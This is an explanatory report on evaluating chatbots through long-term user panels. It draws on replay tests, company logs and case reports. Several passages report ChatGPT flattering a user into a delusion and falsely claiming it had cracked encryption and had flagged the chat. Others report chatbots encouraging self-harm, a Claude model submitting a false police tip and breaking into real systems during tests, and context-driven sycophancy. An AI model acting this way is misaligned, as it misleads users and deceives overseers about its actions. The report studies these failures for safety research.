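# Longitudinal field panels as a complement to pre-deployment AI testing

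## What is a longitudinal field panel, and what is it meant to add?

A longitudinal field panel is a recruited group of people who use an AI system for weeks or months while researchers record their conversations and question them repeatedly. The term "panel" comes from survey research, where it means a fixed sample of people who answer the same questions at intervals. Each round of questions is called a wave. The case for running panels on AI systems starts with the fact that people talk to a chatbot for months, while developers mostly check it in conversations that last minutes.

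Pre-deployment testing includes benchmarks, red teaming and short user studies. A longitudinal field panel would complement these, but it is worth running only if some behaviour or harm takes time to appear. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call impacts "longitudinal effects" if they grow with the length of use or appear only after prolonged use.

### One chatbot, four tests

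Suppose a company has built Harbour, an invented chatbot for everyday advice that keeps notes on its users between conversations.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The company's engineers use a script to run a thousand prompts through Harbour, including one from an imaginary user whose sister has not called for a month, and graders mark each answer. The record contains the answers and a score, but no data about real users. However, the engineers can repeat the test on the next version in an afternoon.

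In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system break its rules. One red teamer poses as an insomniac and spends forty minutes coaxing Harbour into recommending a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. The record shows which attacks worked and how many attempts they took, but it doesn't include people who come to harm without attacking the system. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticises research on red teaming for focusing narrowly on technical exploits and malicious attacks, and for assessing output only after the conversation ends.

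In a field test, ordinary people use the system for realistic purposes. Two hundred volunteers each spend twenty minutes asking Harbour about a family disagreement and then fill in a questionnaire. The company learns how people phrase their questions, how they react to the answers, and whether they found the advice helpful that afternoon.

A longitudinal field panel is a field test that follows the same people over time. The two hundred volunteers use Harbour for twelve weeks, for whatever they like, and answer a wave of questions every two weeks. One member, Dana, begins with recipes and a question about her sister. In week two, Harbour's reply offers several reasons for the sister's silence and suggests a phone call. By week nine, Dana raises the subject most nights, and Harbour's replies support her view that the sister is selfish. Any one of these replies could have passed the benchmark,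 but in the next wave Dana reports seeing friends half as often as she did at the start.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, build their argument on a similar case, in which a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply may acknowledge the person's distress, offer a plausible reading and avoid prohibited content, yet over many sessions the assistant keeps validating one account of events. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. They object to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. Longer test conversations do not justify that inference if graders label only the final answer.

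Mitchell and colleagues add a case in which the amount of text stays the same and only the timing differs. A user who raises signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, but the same ten signals spread across ten weekly sessions may point to a person at higher risk. A tester who sees only one of those weekly sessions would see just one of the ten signals.

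A panel does not replace the older tests. Li and colleagues say explicitly that output checks and studies of long use cannot stand in for each other. A red teamer can find out in a morning whether Harbour gives out overdose instructions, so there is no reason to run a twelve-week panel with two hundred volunteers to answer that question.

### What a panel can measure

Dana's twelve weeks provide evidence about the model, her use of it, and Dana herself. The transcripts show whether the model's replies grow more sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering) and whether it still suggests the phone call. The times, lengths and topics of conversations show how she uses it, and follow-up questions can establish whether she acts on its advice. Researchers mostly have to ask about her life outside the chats, such as her sleep, her friendships or her confidence in her own judgement.

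Psychology already has instruments for that last kind of evidence. Mitchell and colleagues survey validated questionnaires on social isolation, attachment, self-efficacy and well-being, along with newer ones on compulsive chatbot use and emotional dependence. They are wary of instead using software to estimate a person's state of mind from what the person types, because someone who never mentions a symptom may still have it. They also want researchers to stop giving chatbots personality tests and to treat them as interventions, like a therapy or a drug, whose effects on people can be measured.

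One measurement can easily change without the others. Harbour's replies might become flattering, but Dana might ignore the flattery and be fine. She might use Harbour every night because she has an exam, or see fewer friends because she has moved to another city. Li and colleagues point out that if a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because they were isolated, or both.

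Change is not necessarily harmful. People ask for advice because they want to change something, and Li and colleagues cite research in which users of AI companions felt momentarily less lonely after use. They therefore require an assessment to specify an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use. In a panel, the outcome is best specified before the first wave, because organisers will otherwise find plenty of change in twelve weeks and could call any of it harm.

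### Why the answers change

If the transcripts show Harbour agreeing with Dana more in week nine than in week two, at least three things could have caused the change.

One is accumulated context. With each new message, an ordinary chatbot application sends the language model the earlier conversation or a summary of it. Many products also store and send a memory profile, a short list of facts about the user. The model does not change as the user talks to it, but by week nine its input may include a note that Dana's sister is unreliable, and the reply builds on that note.

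Dana may also have changed. Mitchell and colleagues observe that single-session tests assume a user with one clear goal and a stable character, and that neither assumption holds over months of real life. In week two Dana asked why her sister had not called, and in week nine she asks how to deal with a selfish person. Even a model with no memory might accept the premise that the person is selfish.

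The maker may also have updated the system in week six. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study among the threats to internal validity, which is the confidence that an observed difference comes only from the thing under study. Its remedy is to pin the model version, so that every participant uses the same one throughout. This suits an experiment better than a panel meant to observe a product as the public receives it, because after a few months the panel may be using a version that nobody else has. The alternative is to allow updates and log the version behind every conversation, which requires the maker to disclose it.

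Timing helps to separate these causes. An update can reach every member on the same day, while context builds up gradually as each person uses the model. If organisers stagger the start, so that some members are in their first week when Dana is in her ninth, a change that appears in both groups on the same day suggests that the maker updated the model. To distinguish the effect of context from the change in Dana, organisers need a replay test, which puts the same question to the model with and without her history.

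### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried running several kinds of test on the same applications in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The programme began with a pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot had three scenarios. TV Spoilers applications had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for guarding private or dangerous information. Meal Planner applications had to respect diets and allergies, and Pathfinder applications had to give factual travel advice.

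Each application went through three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming and field testing. The test materials are in the appendices to NIST (2025). In model testing, which was similar to a small benchmark, a script sent prepared prompts. The meal planner received eight requests about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get it to give recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own restrictions or preferences. Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and the human testers answered questionnaires.

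NIST turned the labels and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is not valid or reliable. It used averages and medians to combine the answers within each level, then took the highest of the three level scores as the overall score (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, *Branching Out*, 2025). NIST published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
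|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder (travel) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, since each did a different task. Within a single application, the levels gave clearly different results. The meal planner looks far riskier under the script than with ordinary users. The reverse is true of the travel application, and a buyer who saw only its scripted result of 0.72 would have expected less trouble than occurred in the field testers' sessions.

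Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's gap. Users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on automated one-shot prompts, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. NIST's published scores for individual questions allow a rough check on the first explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions about both the scripted and the field dialogues. On those five alone, the meal planner averages 6.30 under the script and 2.84 in the field, while the travel application averages 0.72 and 2.13. Trained annotators therefore also found less wrong with the meal planner's field conversations, so users missing faults cannot fully explain the gap.

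The remaining possible explanation is the prompts. One scripted request was for hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few home cooks are likely to type. But the low field score could also mean that few field testers had a serious allergy, in which case the script tested something that matters and the field test happened to miss it. The data are not enough to tell. Greenberg and colleagues had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, report no margins of error, and note that the meal planner's high scores rest on small samples. The pilot is decent evidence that the choice of test can change the verdict, but it gives little help in deciding which verdict to believe.

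The field test could not have shown change over weeks. Testers chatted freely about a topic of their choice, carried out short assigned tasks and answered a questionnaire after each. One question was how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Researchers could use a panel to ask the same testers a week later whether they had cooked it and whether anyone had felt ill.

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) also required every application to reset to the same starting state and forbade it to adapt to a user from one session to the next. A footnote places "longitudinal user modeling" beyond ARIA's scope but calls it important for future evaluations. The earlier *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) described field testing "across multiple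 sessions", but it already contained the reset rule, so a returning tester would have met an application with no memory of the last visit. The rule makes sense for measurement because every tester faces the same system, but a panel deliberately gives up that uniformity. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### Trials, field studies and simulated users

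Researchers who want to observe long-term use can choose from several designs. Mitchell and colleagues at Google, Cornell and Stanford compared the main ones in August 2026.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system or different ways of using it, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the version or use they assigned. They can also set the topics and pair the transcripts with questionnaires at fixed intervals. However, participants drop out (attrition), people may behave differently when they know their conversations are being logged, and the studies are short. The trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks.

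Field studies, in this sense, observe use as it happens, through diaries, company logs or chats that users donate. They cover many more people and tasks, and the behaviour is natural. But they cannot establish causes, because outside events affect users at the same time. Companies also hold most of the data, and users typing freely may disclose more than they agreed to share.

Simulation replaces the person with a second language model, which plays a user with a given personality over a series of conversations. Researchers can generate thousands of histories without exposing anyone to harm. However, most simulators can run only a few sessions, and the stories become unrealistic as they lengthen. Simulated users also tend to reproduce stereotypes. The most serious limit here is that a simulation cannot reveal a risk that is absent from its training data. Simulation may therefore be a good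 way to examine risks that someone already suspects in Harbour, but a poor way to discover new ones.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the gaps in each design are a reason to combine designs, and a panel is one such combination. It recruits participants and gives them repeated questionnaires, as the trial does, but lets them use the system freely, as in the field study. It also has the trial's problems with dropout and observation, and the field study's difficulty in establishing causes. Organisers can address the difficulty with causes by adding random assignment. If they switched off Harbour's memory for a random hundred of the two hundred members, and only the members with memory lost touch with their friends, memory would be the likely cause.

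Even without that step, a panel shows the order of events. Harbour's logs would show Dana's nightly conversations but nothing about her friends. A single survey in week ten would show that she sees few friends, but not whether that began before or after the nightly conversations. With a questionnaire every fortnight and dated transcripts from the same person, researchers can at least see which came first.

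## What do case reports and company logs show about long use?

The fullest public record of a chatbot's replies getting worse over weeks comes from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. After he stopped believing this, he gave his entire chat history to the New York Times. The newspaper's account, reprinted as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, draws on that transcript of more than 3,000 pages, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT over a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages, sent parts to outside experts and used AI systems to produce daily summaries.

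### Three hundred hours with ChatGPT

Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce. On 6 May he asked it to explain pi, because his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. The conversation drifted into physics, and when Brooks suggested that current ways of modelling the world were too flat, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that exchange as the point where plain and accurate answers gave way to flattery. By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

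On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. Within the first week he had hit the limits of the free version and was paying $20 a month. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported success. Because a broken encryption standard would be an emergency, its next replies urged Brooks to warn people. He sent security professionals and government agencies messages that ChatGPT had drafted, but only one person replied. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and later that a national security agency was probably watching him. Over the three weeks he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

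The case is a slightly awkward argument for panels because the flattery began on the first day, and a patient tester could have elicited it in one long session. The effect on Brooks took longer. He skipped meals, slept little, neglected his work and used up his professional credibility on warnings about a danger that did not exist. A test that ended at midnight on 6 May would have recorded some exaggerated praise and Brooks's remaining doubts, but not these later effects.

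The reporters also ran a rough version of a replay test. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and asked each for the next reply. At every point they tested, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his discovery to Gemini from scratch, it replied that the chance of the discovery being true was close to zero, which finally ended his belief in it. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks worded his question differently and may have used a different version of Gemini. Still, it suggests that the accumulated context caused much of the harm, even though the reporters always supplied fewer than 20 messages. An engineer with a real transcript can therefore run a similar test on a new model in an afternoon. Getting the transcript is harder, and in this case it depended on Brooks posting about his experience on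 Reddit, where the reporters found him.

The transcript is not enough to determine Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he started seeing in July told the reporters that he did not consider Brooks psychotic or clinically delusional. Nobody had measured Brooks's sleep, mood or cannabis use before 6 May, so the experts had to reconstruct them from his messages and his memory. A panel's first wave would have provided those baseline measurements.

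Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the full chats. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Brooks eventually wrote to the company's support desk himself. He first received formulaic replies, then one that acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards". His message was a spontaneous report, the kind drug regulators have long collected through dedicated channels.

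### Other cases, and what the lawsuits allege

Brooks is now suing OpenAI. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports his claims that the product dragged him into a web of lies, caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation. The transcript proves what ChatGPT wrote, but a court would have to decide whether those replies caused the delusion and how much his reputation suffered. The disagreement between the psychiatrist and the therapist shows how hard that could be.

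The other cases have the same limitation. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise press reports for clinicians, describe a man named Taylor whose chats with ChatGPT included replies that encouraged him to shed blood. He later died in what they call a suicide by police. The quoted replies are terrible, but a few lines don't show how many earlier replies urged him to get help, or what else was happening in his life that month.

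Full chat logs provide better evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. One user wanted to keep a chatbot's romantic persona despite the safeguards, and asked it for a ritual message that would restore her. The user then pasted the message into a series of new conversations, improving it each time, and the chatbot replied that the message had produced "emergent behavior". In effect, the user built a memory profile by hand. Switching off Harbour's memory for half the panel, as suggested earlier, would not have stopped someone this determined, and the experiment's organisers would have to read the transcripts to notice.

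Moore and colleagues also summarize the legal background. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional output. The lawsuits and the letter show how seriously lawyers and officials take the problem, but they provide little evidence of how common it is, because people who use a chatbot for a year without incident do not sue.

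### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI confirmed part of the pattern in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

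OpenAI's statement that safeguards can weaken in long conversations deserves considerable weight, because the company can see more of these conversations than anyone else and had no commercial reason to volunteer the weakness. However, the statement gives no figures for the length at which safeguards start to weaken or the share of long conversations in which they do, and it describes the cause only loosely. It also distinguishes two problems that are often treated as one. The first is the very long single conversation, and the second is the user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens a new one, where the model may have no record of it. OpenAI was still researching how to keep safeguards working across conversations.

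Later that year OpenAI reported progress with an updated GPT-5. According to The Decoder, acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent on suicide and from 50 to 97 percent on emotional dependence, and the model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. That last figure is much more reassuring if it counts whole conversations than if it counts replies, because 95 percent reliability per reply would still mean about five bad replies in a conversation with a hundred. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates in May 2026, aimed at risk that emerges gradually.

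### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before that statement, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had passed the company's checks, but OpenAI had to roll it back within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The problem arose in training, when developers rate a model's answers and make the highly rated kind more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

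OpenAI then checked the combined model before release, and three of those checks bear on sycophancy.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers |
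| Live trial (A/B test) with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, which can all rise when a model flatters |

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed the change. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained of absurd, unearned praise, in which the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI also found that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

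This failure is weak evidence for panels, because the flattery was visible in single replies. A benchmark for sycophancy would probably have caught it, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. General release also exposed the fault faster than a panel of two hundred people could have, though this meant trying out the model on a service with 500 million weekly users.

A panel might have helped during the live trial, which in effect measured whether people liked the answer they had just received, and they did. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A panel could ask Dana a month later whether the advice about her sister had been any good. It is unclear whether her opinion would have worsened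 by then, since a flattered user may stay pleased for a long time.

The dates also rule out the update as an explanation of the Brooks case. He asked his question about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the version that called him insightful was one in use after the fix.

### Grief after an update

Withdrawing or replacing a model can hurt people too. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, which reportedly had a cooler manner and flattered users less. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to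 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts about this kind of loss, roughly 20 percent for Replika and 15 percent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The timing makes it fairly convincing that the updates caused the reaction, but the size of the reaction is much less certain. Reddit users choose to post, and an unpopular update may draw angry people who had never posted in the forum before, so the jump from 13 to 38 percent need not mean that any individual's mood changed. De Freitas notes that the study measures language and includes no clinical assessments, and that the posters are probably heavier users than most. He worries that attachment to a chatbot leaves people exposed to a company's decisions, but he does not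 consider the attachment harmful in itself.

Testing the new version on new people could not have revealed this harm, because a volunteer who meets GPT-5 for the first time has lost nothing. The new model was less sycophantic, which improved on the fault OpenAI had been criticised for in April, but the same change distressed some users. To see that distress before a general release, a company would need to find people who had been attached to the old version for months and measure how they were doing before giving them the update. A panel already running in August 2025 would have met these conditions, and it would also have included users who were not bothered by the change.

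### What the logs can count

None of these cases yields a rate. For that, researchers turn to company logs.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT.

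The counts also come from software, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and that the software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. For every 10,000 users, it would flag about ten by mistake, so more than half of its count could be false alarms. In a smaller study by Moore and colleagues, software marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts towards others, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 out of 81. Software can also miss cases, because people use euphemisms for suicide that it may not recognise.

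Anthropic has also published log studies. One found that 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional, which the company defines as involving support, advice or companionship. In another, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly, a problem OpenAI also had with its thumbs-up button. The study measures only the potential for distortion. The logs can include a message that Claude wrote for a user to send to his girlfriend, but they usually don't show whether he sent it or regretted it.

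The logs that Moore and colleagues collected cover far fewer people but contain much more about each one. They hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but a few enormous ones raised the average to 82. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time would therefore have scored mostly short ones.

Conversations in the logs tended to be longer when they included romantic messages or claims by the chatbot to be sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Such talk might keep people hooked, or people who are already hooked might talk this way, and Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of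 cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17 percent in one passage and 33 percent elsewhere. The lower figure may be a slip, since the paper also gives 16.7 percent as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. Either way, the chatbot encouraged violence in between 14 and 27 messages, sent to a handful of people.

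These 19 people came from a support group, press coverage and a survey that asked for volunteers, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. That is a sensible way to study delusional spirals, but the study has no comparison group. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages (more than 80 percent in the paper's introduction), but they counted summarising what the user had just said as sycophancy. Plenty of harmless conversations would score highly on that measure. Researchers would need logs from heavy users who were fine to learn what distinguishes the dangerous conversations, and they would be unlikely to find those users through a support group.

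Medical records, by contrast, can show how patients are doing but don't include chat transcripts. Moore and colleagues mention a review by Olsen and colleagues, who had psychiatrists' case notes but no transcripts, and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

OpenAI came closer to joining the two in its 2025 study of emotional use, run with MIT alongside a four-week trial. Software scanned over three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. This improves on logs alone, but a single survey can't show whether the heavy use or the dependence came first.

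Outsiders can rarely check these company figures. Santa Clara University quotes a warning from Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, that companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. They could give a misleading picture without fabricating anything, just by choosing which studies to release. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases, which might contain early warning signs.

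### How long a problem can sit in the logs

Even a company with full access to its logs can take months to find an incident in them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but did not mention submitting forms. On a page with a tip form, it wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

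Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), although the company gives the second date as 8 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and at least nine more to report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not noticed the tip either. They searched their records after Anthropic's call and found it marked as spam, so no detective had wasted time on it.

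Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip and several other incidents, describes their real-world impact as minimal. It covers only the company's own tests and internal work, so it provides no evidence about people who use a chatbot for months, and a panel would not have caught the tip. The case matters here because of the ten-week delay, which occurred even though Anthropic ran the test itself, had the record, and had no customer's privacy to protect.

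Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The company reported three cases in July, but the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August because they were assembling material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

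People find problems sooner when they monitor use closely from the start. OpenAI describes giving its staff limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had not captured, paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and only then restored access. Panel organisers could do much the same by reading each fortnight's transcripts before sending out the next wave of questions. With two hundred members, that is a manageable amount of reading, though it might not be if a member began writing to Harbour for 14 hours a day.

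## Does a model behave differently after weeks with one person?

A chatbot can answer someone differently after weeks of use because its accumulated context changes, even though the model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training, stay the same.

### How a fixed model changes its answers

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can process at once. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, so it lost the beginning of a conversation after a few exchanges. Some models now accept more than a million tokens (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026).

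A model tends to continue the patterns already in its context window, an effect known as in-context learning. If the last forty replies praised a user's theory, the next one is likely to praise it too. Attackers exploit this by filling the window with examples of forbidden answers until the model produces another. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may operate when nobody intends it, as when a troubled user keeps talking.

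Many products also have a memory system that carries information from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the model's input. A memory profile is simpler because the system inserts it every time, so Harbour would receive the note about Dana's unreliable sister even when Dana asks about something else.

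### Replaying the histories of 38 students

The most direct test of this on real users comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave students at American colleges a chatbot for two weeks and asked them to use it as they normally would use one. It ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in a single continuous conversation. The 38 students in the analysis sent an average of 90 queries each over about ten days. Their histories averaged 34,416 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, and included emails, budgets, coursework and recipes.

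The researchers then needed questions to which a flattering answer would be wrong. They chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, readers had decided that the poster had. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite each post as a short question that any student might ask. In one, the narrator asks whether it was wrong to ask a friend who loves cooking to wear a hairnet because her hair keeps ending up in the food.

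Five models answered these questions with no context, with a student's real history, with a memory profile distilled from that history, and with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-4o judged an answer sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 answers, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

The result of a replay test is a difference between two rates:

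*replay effect = rate of the behaviour with the history − rate without the history*

Suppose Harbour's engineers ask it 100 advice questions twice, once with Dana's nine weeks of history and once without. If 58 answers are sycophantic with the history and 40 without it, the replay effect is the difference, 18 percentage points. This is also a 45 percent increase over 40, so a report should make clear whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. With only 100 answers on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. Suppose the engineers repeat the test with unrelated text as long as Dana's history and get 46 sycophantic answers. Length alone would account for 6 of the 18 points, leaving 12 for what Dana and Harbour had said.

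The table gives the corresponding results from Jain and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with unrelated text | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
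| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |

The "+45%" that the paper reports for Gemini is an increase of 45 percentage points, because the researchers coded each answer as 0 or 1 and estimated the changes by linear regression. An increase of that size takes Gemini from 30 percent to about 75 percent, whereas a relative increase of 45 percent would take it to only about 44 percent. The estimate applies to students who were neither men nor liberals. The paper's other coefficients imply a still very large average increase of about 42 points for the whole group.

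The unrelated text contained conversations about facts and writing tasks, generated with ChatGPT, and nothing about the student. It still raised Gemini's sycophancy by 9 points, compared with 12 for a real history. For GPT 4.1 Mini, it had about as much effect as the real history. A replay test that compares a long history only with an empty one can therefore mistake the effect of length for an effect of the relationship.

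Comparing a model's behavior with and without a user's history can also hide an effect. GPT 5.1 seems unaffected by real histories in that comparison, but unrelated text of the same length made it almost 9 points less sycophantic. Compared with that text, a real history made it roughly 10 points more sycophantic.

Length does not push every model in the same direction, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models about 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions. Inappropriate agreement (agreeing with a claim that called for correction) fell by 1.45 points on average. Technical questions may encourage a more exacting style than general chat does, or the choice of models may explain the difference. Neither team tried the other's text, so for now anyone running a replay test should include a length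 control and not assume whether length will increase or reduce inappropriate agreement.

Llama's results deserve less weight than the others. The model produced gibberish with some long contexts, which is also a failure of long use, though an obvious one, and the researchers had to exclude 38 percent of the real histories and 55 percent of the unrelated texts.

### Agreeing with someone's politics

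Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model adopts a user's point of view without flattering the user. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw two answers per subject, one written with the student's history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their own views.

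Having a history with the student made no significant difference by itself. The answers moved towards the student's views only when the model could work out what those views were. The researchers checked this by asking the model to guess the views and the student to rate the guess. Claude scored about 0.4 points higher when it had a very accurate idea of the student's politics than when it declined to guess, and GPT 4.1 Mini scored about 0.25 points higher.

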